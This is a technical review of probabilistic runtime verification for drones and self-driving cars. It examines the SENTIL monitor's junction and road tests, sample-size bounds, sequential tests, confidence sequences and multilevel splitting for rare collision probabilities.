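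The drawback is that the risk estimate is usually too high, by an average of 4 percentage points in the eight-zone simulations. The researchers set each method's warning threshold so that about 5% of assessments with a true risk of 0.25 or less would trigger an excess warning. On new trajectories, the full method gave excess warnings in 5.04% of such cases and detected 99.84% of risks above 0.25. A monitor that used only the trusted sensor gave excess warnings in 5.41% and detected 90.43%. The vulnerable sensor is therefore worth using, even though an attacker may control it.

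For eight zones, the calculation took a median of 5 milliseconds, and 95% of the calculations took no more than 12.2 milliseconds. Both are far below the 200 milliseconds between readings.

### Three assumptions

The first assumption is that the trusted sensor's readings have not been falsified. When the researchers also fed attacked readings into the filter, the set of possible biases contained the true bias only 53% of the time in the hardest case, compared with at least 99.1% when the filter used only trusted readings. An attacker who reached the trusted sensor could have a similar effect.

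A known limit on the bias is just as important. Removing this limit made the average overestimate of the risk about four times as large, while removing the condition on residuals increased the overestimate by only 1%. Almost all of the precision therefore comes from the 18-millimetre limit, which the engineer has to justify from the physics of the sensor and the attack. The main comparison included no bias above this limit, so it does not show how the monitor performs if the limit is wrong.

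The noise must also be Gaussian with a known variance, and the attacker must not adapt the bias to the current noise or to the drone's true position. The last condition may be hard to meet, because an attacker who also pilots the intruding drone knows roughly where it is, and the proof then no longer applies.

### A drone that changes course

Even when the readings have not been falsified, the computed risk is wrong if the filter's model of the drone's motion is wrong. The November monitor assumes a nearly constant velocity, the kind of model that failed to predict braking in Tiger and Heintz's test flights. In July, *Online Monitoring and Risk Assessment of Non-Cooperative UAVs* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had presented a monitor that combines six motion models: constant velocity, constant acceleration and four rates of turn. It continually updates the probability of each model using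 the readings, the estimated rate of turn and the STL robustness, which here measures the distance to the no-fly zones.

The July monitor predicts the drone's position up to one second ahead and enlarges each zone by the region that should contain the drone with probability 0.95. It gives its first warning when the remaining margin falls to 0.1 metres and its most urgent at 0.02 metres. The margin is a distance, not a probability, so it can't show whether a PrSTL threshold is met.

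The researchers recorded a real indoor flight and simulated three sensors from the recording. In 1,000 simulated runs, the combined filter had a smaller typical position error than any of the six models alone. The researchers did not compare it with an ordinary six-model filter that ignores the zones, so the benefit of including robustness remains unclear. They also did not consider falsified readings. A drone that turns sharply while an attacker shifts its readings would violate the assumptions of both monitors.

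### Limits on the whole distribution

A monitor can also allow for model errors without specifying their cause. In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) consider every distribution over trajectories within a stated distance of the simulator's. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If a drone violates its requirement in 2% of simulated flights and the total variation between the simulated and real distributions is at most 0.05, it violates the requirement in at most 7% of real flights.

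Unlike the November monitor's guarantee, this one covers the formula over the whole trajectory. It does not require a trusted sensor or Gaussian noise, but small changes can leave it without a useful bound. This happens once the total variation reaches the allowed failure probability. In one test, Zhao and colleagues lowered the reference speed of a simulated drone swarm from 6 to 5.9 and estimated the resulting total variation at 0.172. The method could still give a useful bound because they had allowed a failure probability of 0.2. For a requirement of 0.99, the bound stops being useful when the total variation reaches 0.01.

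## A car at a crowded junction: sampling possible trajectories

Adding up the drone's failure probabilities can greatly overstate the risk of a flight, because it counts the same intrusion once for every instant it lasts. A monitor can avoid this by sampling many possible trajectories, evaluating the whole formula on each, and counting each trajectory once. SENTIL, a Rust library that Quansah and Bonnah of Baylor University presented in May 2026, works this way. Its main demonstration is a simulated car at a crowded junction.

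### Three stages

In the first stage, before the drive, the user supplies calibration data consisting of true values paired with the sensor's readings of them. SENTIL subtracts each true value from its reading or, if the error grows with the value being measured, divides the reading by the true value. It then fits a noise model to the results, called residuals. The user can choose a standard distribution such as a Gaussian, a mixture of several Gaussians, or the list of residuals itself, from which SENTIL draws at random.

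The second stage begins when a reading arrives during the drive. SENTIL uses the noise model to generate candidates for the true signal and computes the formula's robustness on each one. In the third stage, it estimates the satisfaction probability as the share of candidates with robustness above zero and adds a confidence interval.

Suppose a radar has residuals of 0.2, −0.1, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.3 metres. It reads 6, 5.25 and 5.6 metres at three successive moments, and the distance must stay above 5 metres. The robustness of the readings is 0.25 metres, so a deterministic monitor reports that the requirement holds. The program generates a candidate trajectory by subtracting a randomly chosen residual from each reading.

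| Candidate | Distances at the three moments (m) | Robustness (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8, 5.35, 5.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 6.3, 4.85, 5.3 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 5.7, 5.55, 5.7 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 5.6, 5.05, 5.4 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 6.1, 4.95, 5.3 | −0.05 |

Three of the five candidates satisfy the formula, so the estimated satisfaction probability is 0.6. Five candidates are far too few in practice, but here the estimate happens to equal the exact probability under the noise model. Only the middle reading is close enough to the 5-metre limit for a residual to bring it below, and two of the five residuals do so.

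The published algorithm does not specify whether to subtract or add the residuals. Subtraction is correct here, because a residual is the reading minus the true value. Adding them would give a probability of 0.8 in this example. The choice matters if the sensor tends to read too high or too low, but not if its errors are symmetric around zero.

A bigger gap is that the noise model leaves out how long errors last. The algorithm collects the residuals in a set and ignores their order, so it treats an error that changes at every reading the same as one that persists for a minute. Suppose ten readings of the distance are all two standard deviations above the limit and the errors are Gaussian. The probability that all ten true distances were safe is 0.977 if one error persists throughout, but only 0.79 if the errors are independent. A user who wants a meaningful probability for a whole trajectory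 therefore has to model the duration of errors as well as their size.

### Second 347

Quansah and Bonnah connected SENTIL to Apollo, a software system for self-driving cars, and let Apollo drive a car through a virtual city in the CARLA simulator. The connection took 234 lines of code. The drive lasted 15 minutes and covered 8.2 kilometres, with motorway merging, junctions and emergency braking. The requirement had three parts:

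- The car stays within 0.3 metres of its intended line.
- Every obstacle stays more than 5 metres away.
- At every moment in the next 60 seconds, the probability of avoiding a collision for ten seconds is at least 0.99.

The third part, as a formula, is

G[0,60] ( P≥0.99 ( G[0,10] no_collision ) )

The threshold applies to the whole ten-second trajectory, and the outer "always" repeats the check at each moment.

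At second 347, the car was crossing a congested junction. It was within 0.3 metres of its line, so the lane-keeping check passed, and its planned path was clear. But SENTIL estimated the probability of ten seconds without a collision at 0.94, below the required threshold, and this triggered a safety intervention. Quansah and Bonnah attribute the estimated 6% chance of a collision to uncertainty about where the pedestrians would walk. The car slowed and left more room to the side, and within 1.8 seconds the estimate met the threshold again.

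They present the episode as a violation that deterministic monitoring misses. The lane-keeping check is a weak comparison, though, because it does not involve pedestrians. The five-metre rule is more relevant, but they do not report whether the car met it at second 347. If a pedestrian was within 5 metres, as is likely at a crowded junction, the deterministic part of the requirement had already failed. A deterministic monitor could also have compared the planned path with the pedestrians' expected positions and required a wide margin between them.

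The recovery is also hard to interpret, because the requirement covers only the next ten seconds. Suppose the pedestrians are at a crossing 60 metres away. At 10 metres per second, the car reaches them in six seconds, so the estimate includes the risk of hitting them. At 5 metres per second, it takes 12 seconds, and the crossing falls outside the window. The estimated probability then rises even if the pedestrians are just as likely to step into the road. Slowing down makes the car safer, since it can stop in a shorter distance, but the rise in the estimate may be larger than the improvement in safety.

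### Where the pedestrians' futures come from

SENTIL's algorithm generates candidates by applying sensor noise to a reading, which represents uncertainty about where a pedestrian is now. But the collision requirement depends on where the pedestrian will be during the next ten seconds, which cannot be derived from sensor noise.

Suppose a pedestrian stands on the kerb, 1.5 metres from the car's path, and the position error has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. In practically every candidate, the pedestrian is still on the kerb, so the estimated collision probability is zero. If 6% of people standing there step out in front of the car, the true probability is 0.06.

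The estimate of 0.94 must therefore have come from an additional model of how pedestrians move, which Quansah and Bonnah do not describe. SENTIL receives Apollo's planned trajectories and control commands along with the sensor data, but these concern the car. The program may have extended each pedestrian's path in a straight line and added noise, or used several predicted paths with a probability for each. These methods could give very different results at the same junction.

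Other uses of sampling do have the kind of model that is missing here. In another of their studies, Quansah and Bonnah estimated the probability that a cell's daily rhythm persists for ten days by randomly simulating its chemical reactions, so every trajectory came from an explicit model of what happens next. SENTIL could monitor a car in the same way if it had a simulator of pedestrians that ran fast enough.

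### How many samples fit into a cycle

The simulated car supplied 500 readings a second, which left SENTIL 2 milliseconds to process each one. The median processing time was 0.64 milliseconds, and 99% of readings took no more than 1.83 milliseconds. Quansah and Bonnah do not state how many candidates SENTIL generated in that time.

Their other measurements allow a rough estimate of how many trajectories can be drawn in 0.64 milliseconds. On the same server, they drew 100,000 trajectories from each of five simulation models, which took the main processor 0.17 seconds for the fastest model and 173 seconds for the slowest. In 0.64 milliseconds, it could therefore draw about 380 trajectories of the fastest model, but less than one of the slowest. A simple pedestrian model with a coarse time step might allow more, and the monitor could also update the probability less often than at every reading.

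Raising the alarm does not require many samples. If 47 of 50 candidates avoid a collision, the estimate is 0.94 and the 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 0.98, entirely below the 0.99 threshold. Confirming a recovery requires far more. If all 50 candidates avoid a collision, the estimate is 1, but the lower end of SENTIL's interval is only 0.93. The lower end reaches 0.99 only with at least 381 candidates, all collision-free. The reported recovery within 1.8 seconds may therefore mean only that the estimate rose above 0.99, not that there were enough samples to show that the requirement held.

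### Whether the alarm was right

The researchers could have tested this estimate in the simulator by restoring the scene at second 347, switching off the intervention and running it 1,000 times with different pedestrian behaviour. If 0.94 was correct, about 60 runs should have ended in a collision. They report no such test, and they give no count of false alarms or missed dangers over the 15 minutes.

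This one drive is not enough to answer the question, because a run without a collision is almost as likely if the probability is 0.94 as if it is 0.99. The car also slowed down, so the future to which the estimate applied never happened. The drive shows that SENTIL can trigger a response as part of a control loop, but it provides no evidence that a monitor with this threshold prevents collisions.

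In their altitude experiment, Tiger and Heintz compared every verdict with the drone's true altitude to measure the rates of both kinds of mistake. Their rule for checking predictions could also work at the junction. One second after each prediction, the monitor would check whether the pedestrians were where it had predicted. This is possible even on a real road, where nobody can rerun the scene.

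### Plus or minus infinity

For ordinary STL formulas, SENTIL returns the usual robustness. For a formula that begins with the probability operator, it returns plus infinity if the satisfaction probability meets the threshold and minus infinity if it does not. The output therefore doesn't show how far the estimate is from the threshold. For example, estimates of 0.989 and 0.5, both below the threshold, give the same result.

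This affects longer formulas too. Suppose the car is 0.2 metres from its intended line, the nearest obstacle is 6.5 metres away, and the collision-free probability is 0.995. The three parts have values of 0.1, 1.5 and plus infinity. Joining them with "and" gives the smallest value, 0.1, which contains no information about the collision risk. If the probability falls to 0.94, the result is minus infinity whatever the other two margins are.

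SENTIL displays the estimated probability separately, so a human operator can still see it. A program that reads only the robustness can't determine whether the risk is slowly rising or how much the car needs to slow down. The difference between the estimate and the threshold, −0.05 here, would be more useful. Yan and colleagues use a margin of this kind for their risk levels.

Another gap in the formal definition is that it evaluates the inner formula only at time zero, so the probability has the same value throughout the 60 seconds of the outer "always". For the junction formula to make sense, the monitor has to recalculate the probability at each moment from the latest data. The published evaluation procedure does not cover this, because it has no step for the probability operator.

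### Two hours on the road

Quansah and Bonnah also tested SENTIL in a real self-driving car. They installed a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer that costs about 55 dollars, in the boot and drove 87 kilometres in two hours on city streets and motorways. The computer received 85 sets of readings a second from the car's cameras, laser scanner, motion sensors and GPS. For each set, it evaluated 60 formulas, some deterministic and some with probability thresholds.

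The monitor had 11.76 milliseconds to complete each cycle. Over 612,000 cycles, it took 9.57 milliseconds on average and 11.09 at most, so it never missed its deadline. Memory use stayed at 12.3 megabytes. SENTIL reported 23 violations during the drive. In three of them, the estimated probability of avoiding a collision fell below its threshold while the car was merging in dense traffic.

These figures show that a cheap computer can run the monitor for two hours without falling behind. They are much weaker evidence that the probabilities are accurate. Quansah and Bonnah do not list the 60 formulas or say how many have probability thresholds. They also do not report the number of candidates, the model of other drivers, or whether the three alarms coincided with dangerous situations, such as hard braking or a near miss.

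The available time again seems to allow only a small number of candidates. A ten-second signal at 85 readings a second has 850 values. In SENTIL's benchmark for a simple "always" formula, the server needed about 0.08 microseconds per value. At that speed, one processor core could evaluate roughly 140 candidates in 9.57 milliseconds, and that total would have to cover all the probabilistic formulas. The Raspberry Pi has four cores, but each is slower than one of the server's. A coarser time step would allow more candidates but could miss short violations.

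Calibration is harder on a road than in a simulator, because a simulator supplies the true position of every object. On a real car, an engineer needs a more accurate reference instrument to measure the sensors' errors. Quansah and Bonnah also require calibration data from representative conditions, which for this drive means several kinds of weather.

### Speed

At the junction, a monitor based on RTAMT took a median of 47 milliseconds per reading, compared with 0.64 milliseconds for SENTIL. Quansah and Bonnah conclude that RTAMT could handle only 20 readings a second instead of 500. This result is surprising given other measurements of RTAMT. The table gives processing times for deterministic robustness, except for SENTIL at the junction, where the requirement included a probability.

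| Measurement | RTAMT (µs per reading) | Faster monitor (µs per reading) |
|---|---|---|
| Quansah and Bonnah, junction | 47,000 | SENTIL: 640 |
| Quansah and Bonnah, benchmark | 2.8 to 9.4 | SENTIL: 0.08 to 0.17 |
| Thomsen and colleagues, formulas without "until" | 3.1 to 4.8 | MSTLO: 0.16 to 0.40 |
| Ulus | 15 to 165 | Reelay: 0.41 to 1.4 |

The last row comes from *Reelay* (Ulus, 2026), which presents another deterministic monitor, written in C++. In that comparison, RTAMT did not finish one group of formulas. For the others, its processing time grew with the length of the time window, up to 165 microseconds for 1,000 steps. If the growth continued at the same rate, a window of 5,000 steps, or ten seconds at 500 readings a second, would take about 700 microseconds, still well within the 2 milliseconds available at the junction.

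The program may have taken 47 milliseconds because it re-evaluated the entire ten-second window whenever a reading arrived. At the speed of RTAMT's slowest formula in the SENTIL benchmark, evaluating 5,000 readings takes 47 milliseconds. This explanation is a guess, because Quansah and Bonnah do not describe how they set up the comparison. If it is right, most of the difference comes from how they used RTAMT, since a monitor that updates its result incrementally does not need to repeat this work.

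Whatever the explanation, the speed has little to do with probability. Thomsen and colleagues' monitor is also written in Rust, and even when called from Python it was 10 to 13 times as fast as RTAMT's discrete-time monitor on most formulas. Ulus measured differences of roughly 40 to 350 times with the C++ version of Reelay. Neither tool computes probabilities. SENTIL was 35 to 63 times as fast as RTAMT on deterministic formulas, and it uses the same monotonic deque as MSTLO. Quansah and Bonnah proved the deque algorithm correct for windowed minima in the proof-checking language Lean, but their proof does not cover the sampling.

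Probability makes monitoring slower. A monitor that evaluates a formula on 1,000 candidate trajectories does about 1,000 times as much work as a deterministic monitor with the same code. SENTIL's efficient evaluation leaves time for more samples. Quansah and Bonnah do not report running SENTIL on the same formula with and without a probability threshold, which would show how much the threshold slows monitoring.

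Several statements in their text also disagree with the paper's own figures.

| Statement in the text | Figures elsewhere in the paper |
|---|---|
| SENTIL is 14 to 31 times as fast as RTAMT on discrete-time signals | 34.6 to 62.7 times |
| RTAMT's 47 ms exceeds the Raspberry Pi's 11.76 ms deadline by a factor of 47 | a factor of 4 |
| RTAMT needed 47 ms on the same hardware as the road test | the 47 ms come from the junction test, which ran on a server |
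| Connecting SENTIL to other software adds less than 0.5% to the running time | 1.9% to 4.8% |

The general speed claims also vary. The abstract reports a speedup of 10 to 1,000 times over existing tools, while the conclusion reports 10 to 10,000 times. In the dense-time benchmark, SENTIL was 383 times as fast as the Python version of RTAMT but only six times as fast as Breach. Because of these differences, an engineer should measure SENTIL's speed on the intended formulas and hardware before relying on a published factor.

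### Earlier monitors and later use

Quansah and Bonnah write that no practical implementation of runtime verification for PrSTL existed before theirs. That claim is too broad if it means monitoring STL formulas with probability thresholds, because Tiger and Heintz had implemented ProbSTL by 2020 and tested it on a simulated drone. ProbSTL built on a probabilistic logic for monitoring uncertain data that they had proposed in 2016. Quansah and Bonnah cite Tiger and Heintz's 2020 paper only as an example of motion planning and leave ProbSTL out of their comparison of tools.

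It is easier to defend the narrower claim that SENTIL's language allows a threshold on an entire formula, whereas ProbSTL applies its thresholds to single moments. SENTIL also connects to Apollo, Simulink and other widely used software. Quansah and Bonnah credit the logic to Sadigh and Kapoor, but those two attach the threshold to each inequality. SENTIL's syntax is closer to the version by Yoo and Belta, which the paper does not cite.

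No published work up to early December 2026 independently uses or replicates SENTIL. Yan and colleagues, who presented their PrSTL monitor for drones that November, built their own software and do not cite SENTIL. Quansah and Bonnah describe their code as open source and list scripts for repeating the speed and confidence-interval tests, but they list none for the junction or the road drive. Other researchers would therefore have to reconstruct both cases, including the missing model of pedestrians and drivers.

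## A one-in-ten-million collision limit: how much data a threshold needs

Suppose a manufacturer wants the chance of a collision in any ten-second period to be at most one in ten million:

P≥0.9999999 [ G[0,10] no_collision ]

Ten million such periods amount to about 28,000 hours. A car that exactly met the limit and drove for an hour a day would have a collision roughly once every 76 years. SENTIL would check this requirement by statistical model checking, sampling trajectories as it did at the junction. PRISM is a program that analyses probabilistic models, and its manual page *Statistical Model Checking* recommends this method for models too large to analyse exactly.

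### Choosing the number of samples in advance

Let p be the true satisfaction probability and p̂ the fraction of N independent trajectories that satisfy the formula. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that p̂ is wrong by ε or more:

Pr( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²)

To keep this chance at or below δ, we set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for N:

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the formula gives 3.689/0.0002, or 18,445 trajectories. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number.

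The formula works for any p because it allows for the worst case, p = 0.5, where the results vary most. They vary much less when p is near 0.99, where about 380 trajectories would normally give the same accuracy. The formula is impractical for the collision limit, because estimating the probability to within one in ten million would take 184 trillion trajectories.

### Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals

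After collecting the samples, a monitor can use the observed fraction to calculate a narrower interval. A Wilson interval contains every value of p for which the observed fraction is within z standard deviations of p. The standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/N), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval is approximate because it treats the number of successes as Gaussian.

A Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution. It excludes a value of p if either a count at least as high as the observed one or a count at least as low would have a probability below 2.5%. At least 95% of such intervals contain the true value, but they are usually wider than Wilson intervals.

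Quansah and Bonnah tested both methods with 100 samples per interval and 10,000 intervals for each known probability. The table shows how many of the 95% intervals contained the true value.

| True probability | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96.7% | 98.2% |
| 0.10 | 93.6% | 95.6% |
| 0.30 | 93.8% | 96.4% |
| 0.50 | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| 0.90 | 94.0% | 95.7% |

They recommend Wilson intervals where speed matters and Clopper-Pearson intervals for safety-critical work. Elsewhere in the paper, they report 95.3% coverage for a true probability of 0.1, but the binomial distribution gives 93.6% for Wilson intervals with 100 samples, which agrees with the table.

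The test did not include probabilities near 0.99, where many safety thresholds lie. When the true probability is exactly 0.99, only 92.1% of Wilson intervals from 100 samples contain it. The other 7.9% come from samples with three or more failures and lie entirely below 0.99, so a monitor would report a violation even though the car just meets the requirement. In this case, 98.2% of Clopper-Pearson intervals contain the true value.

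### No collisions in 30 million runs

If the chance of a collision is q or more, the chance of N collision-free trajectories is at most (1 − q)^N. To rule out such a high q at 95% confidence, the engineer needs enough clean trajectories to make this chance 0.05 or less:

N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

For a limit of 0.01, the formula gives 299 trajectories. SENTIL's Wilson interval needs 381 because it is approximate and two-sided. For a limit of one in ten million, the formula gives 29,957,322. If one collision occurs, the required number of trajectories rises to about 47 million.

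To pass such a test reliably, a car must be much safer than the limit. If its collision probability is exactly one in ten million, it has only a 5% chance of completing 30 million runs without a collision. Even at one in a hundred million, the chance is 74%.

One car would have to drive non-stop for about 83,000 hours, or nine and a half years, to cover 30 million ten-second periods. SENTIL's two-hour road drive contained 720 separate periods. Even if none of them contained a collision, they would show only that the probability is below about 0.4%. The monitor evaluated a new window at every reading, but overlapping windows share most of their data, so they do not count as separate runs.

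### Wald's sequential test

Often the engineer only needs to know whether the requirement holds, and clear cases should take fewer samples than borderline ones. Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, compares two probabilities after every run and stops once the data clearly favour one. For example, the two could be the requirement of 0.99 and 0.98, a level at which the engineer definitely wants to reject the car, with a 5% chance of error in each case.

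The test tracks a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if p is 0.98, divided by their probability if p is 0.99. The ratio starts at 1.

- After a successful run, the program multiplies the ratio by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.990.
- After a failure, it multiplies the ratio by 0.02/0.01, or 2.
- If the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, it rejects the car.
- If the ratio falls to 1/19, it accepts the car.

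Five failures in a row raise the ratio to 32, so the program rejects the car after five runs. With no failures, it accepts the car after 291 runs. One failure cancels the effect of about 68 successes, so a car with a single failure needs 360 runs to be accepted.

*Simulation + Hypothesis Testing for Solving the Probabilistic Model Checking Problem* (Legay and Viswanathan, 2009) presents the test as an acceptance line and a rejection line. With f failures in n runs, the program here rejects if f ≥ 0.0144n + 4.19 and accepts if f ≤ 0.0144n − 4.19. After 1,000 runs, it rejects at 19 or more failures, accepts at 10 or fewer, and continues in between.

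The test takes about 850 runs on average if the true probability is 0.99 and 680 if it is 0.98. A test with a fixed number of runs would need roughly 1,600 for the same error rates. The 5% limits do not apply if the true probability lies between the two values. At 0.985, the test accepts the car about 42% of the time, although the car does not meet the requirement.

Quansah and Bonnah checked SENTIL's version of Wald's test in 5,000 trials and found error rates of 4.8% and 4.9%. They used probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, which take only about 30 samples on average to distinguish. Wald's test does little to reduce the data needed for the collision limit. To choose between rates of one and two collisions in ten million runs, it needs 29.4 million runs without a collision.

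### Counting real operations

Simulated trajectories are easy to generate and independent, but they come from the model, so even 30 million of them can't be used to detect that the model is wrong. Data from real operation avoids this problem. *Statistical Runtime Checking of Probabilistic Properties* (Sammapun, Lee and Sokolsky, 2007) shows how to check a probability threshold on a running system. A monitor observes only one long run, so the method divides that run into repeated episodes of the form "given that A happened, did B follow?" In the paper's example, A is the start of a computing task, B is its completion before the deadline, and the probability of B given A should be above 0.8.

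The monitor counts the episodes and calculates a z-score, the distance between the observed fraction and the threshold in standard deviations. If the threshold is 0.8 and 73 of 100 tasks finish in time, the standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 0.04, and the z-score is (0.73 − 0.8)/0.04, or −1.75. A one-sided test at 95% confidence reports a violation when the z-score is below −1.645, so this system fails the test.

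Sammapun and colleagues allow only events as samples, not conditions that last for a time. Suppose a condition holds in 77 of 100 observed states. The z-score is −0.75, so the monitor reports no violation. If the program records states ten times as often, the same run might give 770 of 1,000 and a z-score of −2.37, so the monitor would report a violation even though the system has not changed. A car monitor that counted every radar reading as a separate sample would make the same mistake.

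Real systems also change over time, so Sammapun and colleagues use a sliding window with a fixed number of recent episodes. Suppose 950 of 1,000 tasks meet their deadlines under normal load, and then only 60 of 100 do during an overload. The overall fraction is still 92%, but the fraction in a window of the last 100 tasks is 60%, which is clearly a violation.

A short window doesn't provide enough data to confirm a strict requirement, though. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive for an hour a day. Together they complete 360,000 ten-second periods a day, so they need about 83 days to reach 30 million periods. If the manufacturer updates the software every month, each version is replaced before the cars have collected enough data on it.

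In *Monitoring probabilistic properties*, Grunske and Zhang (2009) use sequential tests instead. They tried their monitor, ProMo, on an example system for medical assistance in remote areas. A sequential test stops when it reaches a verdict, so a monitor has to restart it to detect later changes, and each restart adds another chance of error.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime verification in uncertain environment based on probabilistic model learning*, criticize these methods for assessing what has already happened, and use past runs to predict instead. Their program learns a Markov chain from recorded events and calculates, from the current state, the probability that the requirement will hold. The result again depends on a model, though one learned from real data.

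### Five hundred intervals a second

An ordinary interval's 95% confidence level applies to a single calculation. At the junction, SENTIL received 500 readings a second. If it computed a new 95% interval for each reading and the errors were independent, about 25 intervals a second would miss the true probability. Most misses would not matter while the probability is far from the threshold, but near it they could cause false alarms or hide violations.

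Each of these intervals concerns a different probability, because the scene keeps changing. The monitor can use the union bound to keep the chance that any interval is wrong to at most 0.05. A 15-minute drive has 450,000 readings, so each interval is allowed an error probability of 0.05/450,000. Confirming a probability of at least 0.99 then takes 1,594 trajectories per reading instead of 299, even if every sampled trajectory satisfies the requirement.

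The problem is different when a monitor keeps adding data to one estimate, such as a fleet's success rate. Successive errors are closely related, so intervals that miss the true value come in long stretches. If a 95% interval is recalculated at ten equally spaced sample sizes of Gaussian data, the chance of at least one miss is about 19%. If the recalculation continues indefinitely, a miss is certain to occur. An operator who stops at the first favourable interval may therefore be stopping at a miss.

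A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals that, with at least 95% probability, *all* contain the true value, however long the series continues. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, a 2026 paper, proves that this is equivalent to having 95% confidence at any stopping time chosen from the data. The worst time to stop is at the first interval that misses the true value, so a guarantee that covers every stopping time must limit the chance of any miss to 5%.

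The simplest construction, which *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses, divides the permitted error δ among all possible looks. The nth look gets 6δ/(π²n²), and these shares add up to δ. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the interval for each look. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, take advantage of the close relation between successive estimates and obtain narrower intervals. For results of 0 or 1, one of their formulas gives

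p̂ ± 0.85 √( (ln ln(2n) + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ)) / n )

| Method, at 95% confidence | Error limit after 18,445 runs | Runs needed for an error limit of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, one look | 0.010 | 18,445 |
| Howard and colleagues, unlimited looks | 0.016 | about 45,400 |
| Error divided among looks | 0.025 | about 139,400 |

Another of their methods gives intervals less than twice as wide as ordinary ones for sample sizes that span five orders of magnitude. Because the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, an interval twice as wide needs about four times as many samples to match the ordinary width.

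### Testing by betting

Recent runtime monitors often use a related method, which *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains as a series of bets against a model. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by a payoff after every observation. It must set the payoffs in advance so that, if the model is correct, the stake does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. The monitor raises an alarm at 20, so its false-alarm probability is at most 5% over a run of any length.

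In one of their examples, a robot should move in the intended direction with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. Each move multiplies the stake by 1.1 if the robot goes in that direction and by 0.4 if it does not. The bet is fair because the average multiplier is at most 0.995 when the requirement holds. If wind raises the true probability to 0.95, a stake of 1 tends to grow by about 4.6% per move and reaches 20 after roughly 67 moves.

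Wald's likelihood ratio is also a bet of this kind. If a car fails with probability 0.01, the average payoff is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1. The failure probability may vary from run to run, as long as it never exceeds 0.01 given what has happened so far.

To show that a requirement *holds*, the monitor bets on success. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, a paper from October 2026, tests the hypothesis that an event has at least a given probability at every step. If the event is a failure and the limit is 0.01, the largest fair bet multiplies the stake by 1/0.99 after each success and permanently reduces it to zero after a failure. The stake reaches 20 after 299 clean runs, the same number as before, so continuous checking requires no extra runs with this bet. Smaller bets keep part of the stake after a failure but take longer to reach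 20.

A long good record can delay an alarm. If a car fails in five of its first 1,000 runs, Wald's payoffs reduce the monitor's stake to 0.0013. If the failure probability then rises to 5%, the monitor needs about 385 more runs to raise an alarm, compared with 120 if it had started at the change. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) handles changes at unknown times by accumulating evidence separately from each possible starting time. The false-alarm guarantee still holds if the bets from all these starting times split one initial stake, but each bet then starts with less and takes longer to reach the alarm level.

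Three recent monitors use such guarantees for different purposes:

- Kurečka and colleagues test whether a system still behaves as its model allows. They do not assume that its behaviour stays the same over time. In 925 test cases, their monitor generally detected errors sooner than earlier methods.
- Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, score a model's prediction of each next state and calculate a confidence sequence for the average score. One step takes 0.2 to 0.26 milliseconds. On eight benchmark systems, the monitor recognised badly distorted models as worse than the true one after about 29 to 52 observations on average. With milder distortions, it was still undecided after 1,000 observations on three of the eight.
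- Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, check a learned safety function whose expected value should never rise. Computing the function and updating the monitor take 0.43 milliseconds per step. The false-alarm limit applies to each episode separately, so at 5%, up to five false alarms are to be expected in 100 episodes.

All three check the assumptions behind a safety calculation, and none evaluates an STL formula with a probability threshold. An alarm means that these assumptions have probably failed, not that an accident is about to happen.

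### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting lets an engineer estimate a one-in-ten-million probability from a simulator while avoiding most of the uneventful runs. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones, called levels. For example, before a car hits another vehicle, it must come within 5 metres, then 2 metres, then half a metre. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains that the probability of the rare event is the product of the probabilities of reaching each level from the one before.

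The adaptive version selects the levels during the calculation. Norden and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, describe a basic form that discards a fixed fraction of the samples each time. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) uses robustness to define the levels. With 1,000 trajectories and a discarded fraction of 90%, the procedure is as follows:

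1. Simulate 1,000 trajectories and compute the robustness of each, here the smallest gap to another vehicle.
2. Keep the 100 trajectories with the lowest robustness. The highest value among them becomes the next level.
3. Discard the other 900 and replace them with copies of the 100 survivors. Each copy follows the survivor's path until it first reaches the level, and the simulator then continues with new random numbers.
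4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 100 trajectories end in a collision.
5. Multiply the fractions that reached each level.

If a trajectory has a one-in-ten chance of reaching each level from the one before, its chance of reaching the seventh is 0.1⁷, or one in ten million. Estimating this probability takes 1,000 complete simulations and 5,400 partial ones. Under ideal conditions, the standard error is about 25% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 159 million trajectories for the same accuracy.

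The method works well only if low robustness signals that a collision is becoming more likely. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the gap may drop from 20 metres to zero almost without warning, and the trajectories that the program keeps may be irrelevant to this danger. The copies also share parts of their past, so a Wilson interval is not valid for the result. An engineer can instead repeat the whole procedure several times and compare the estimates.

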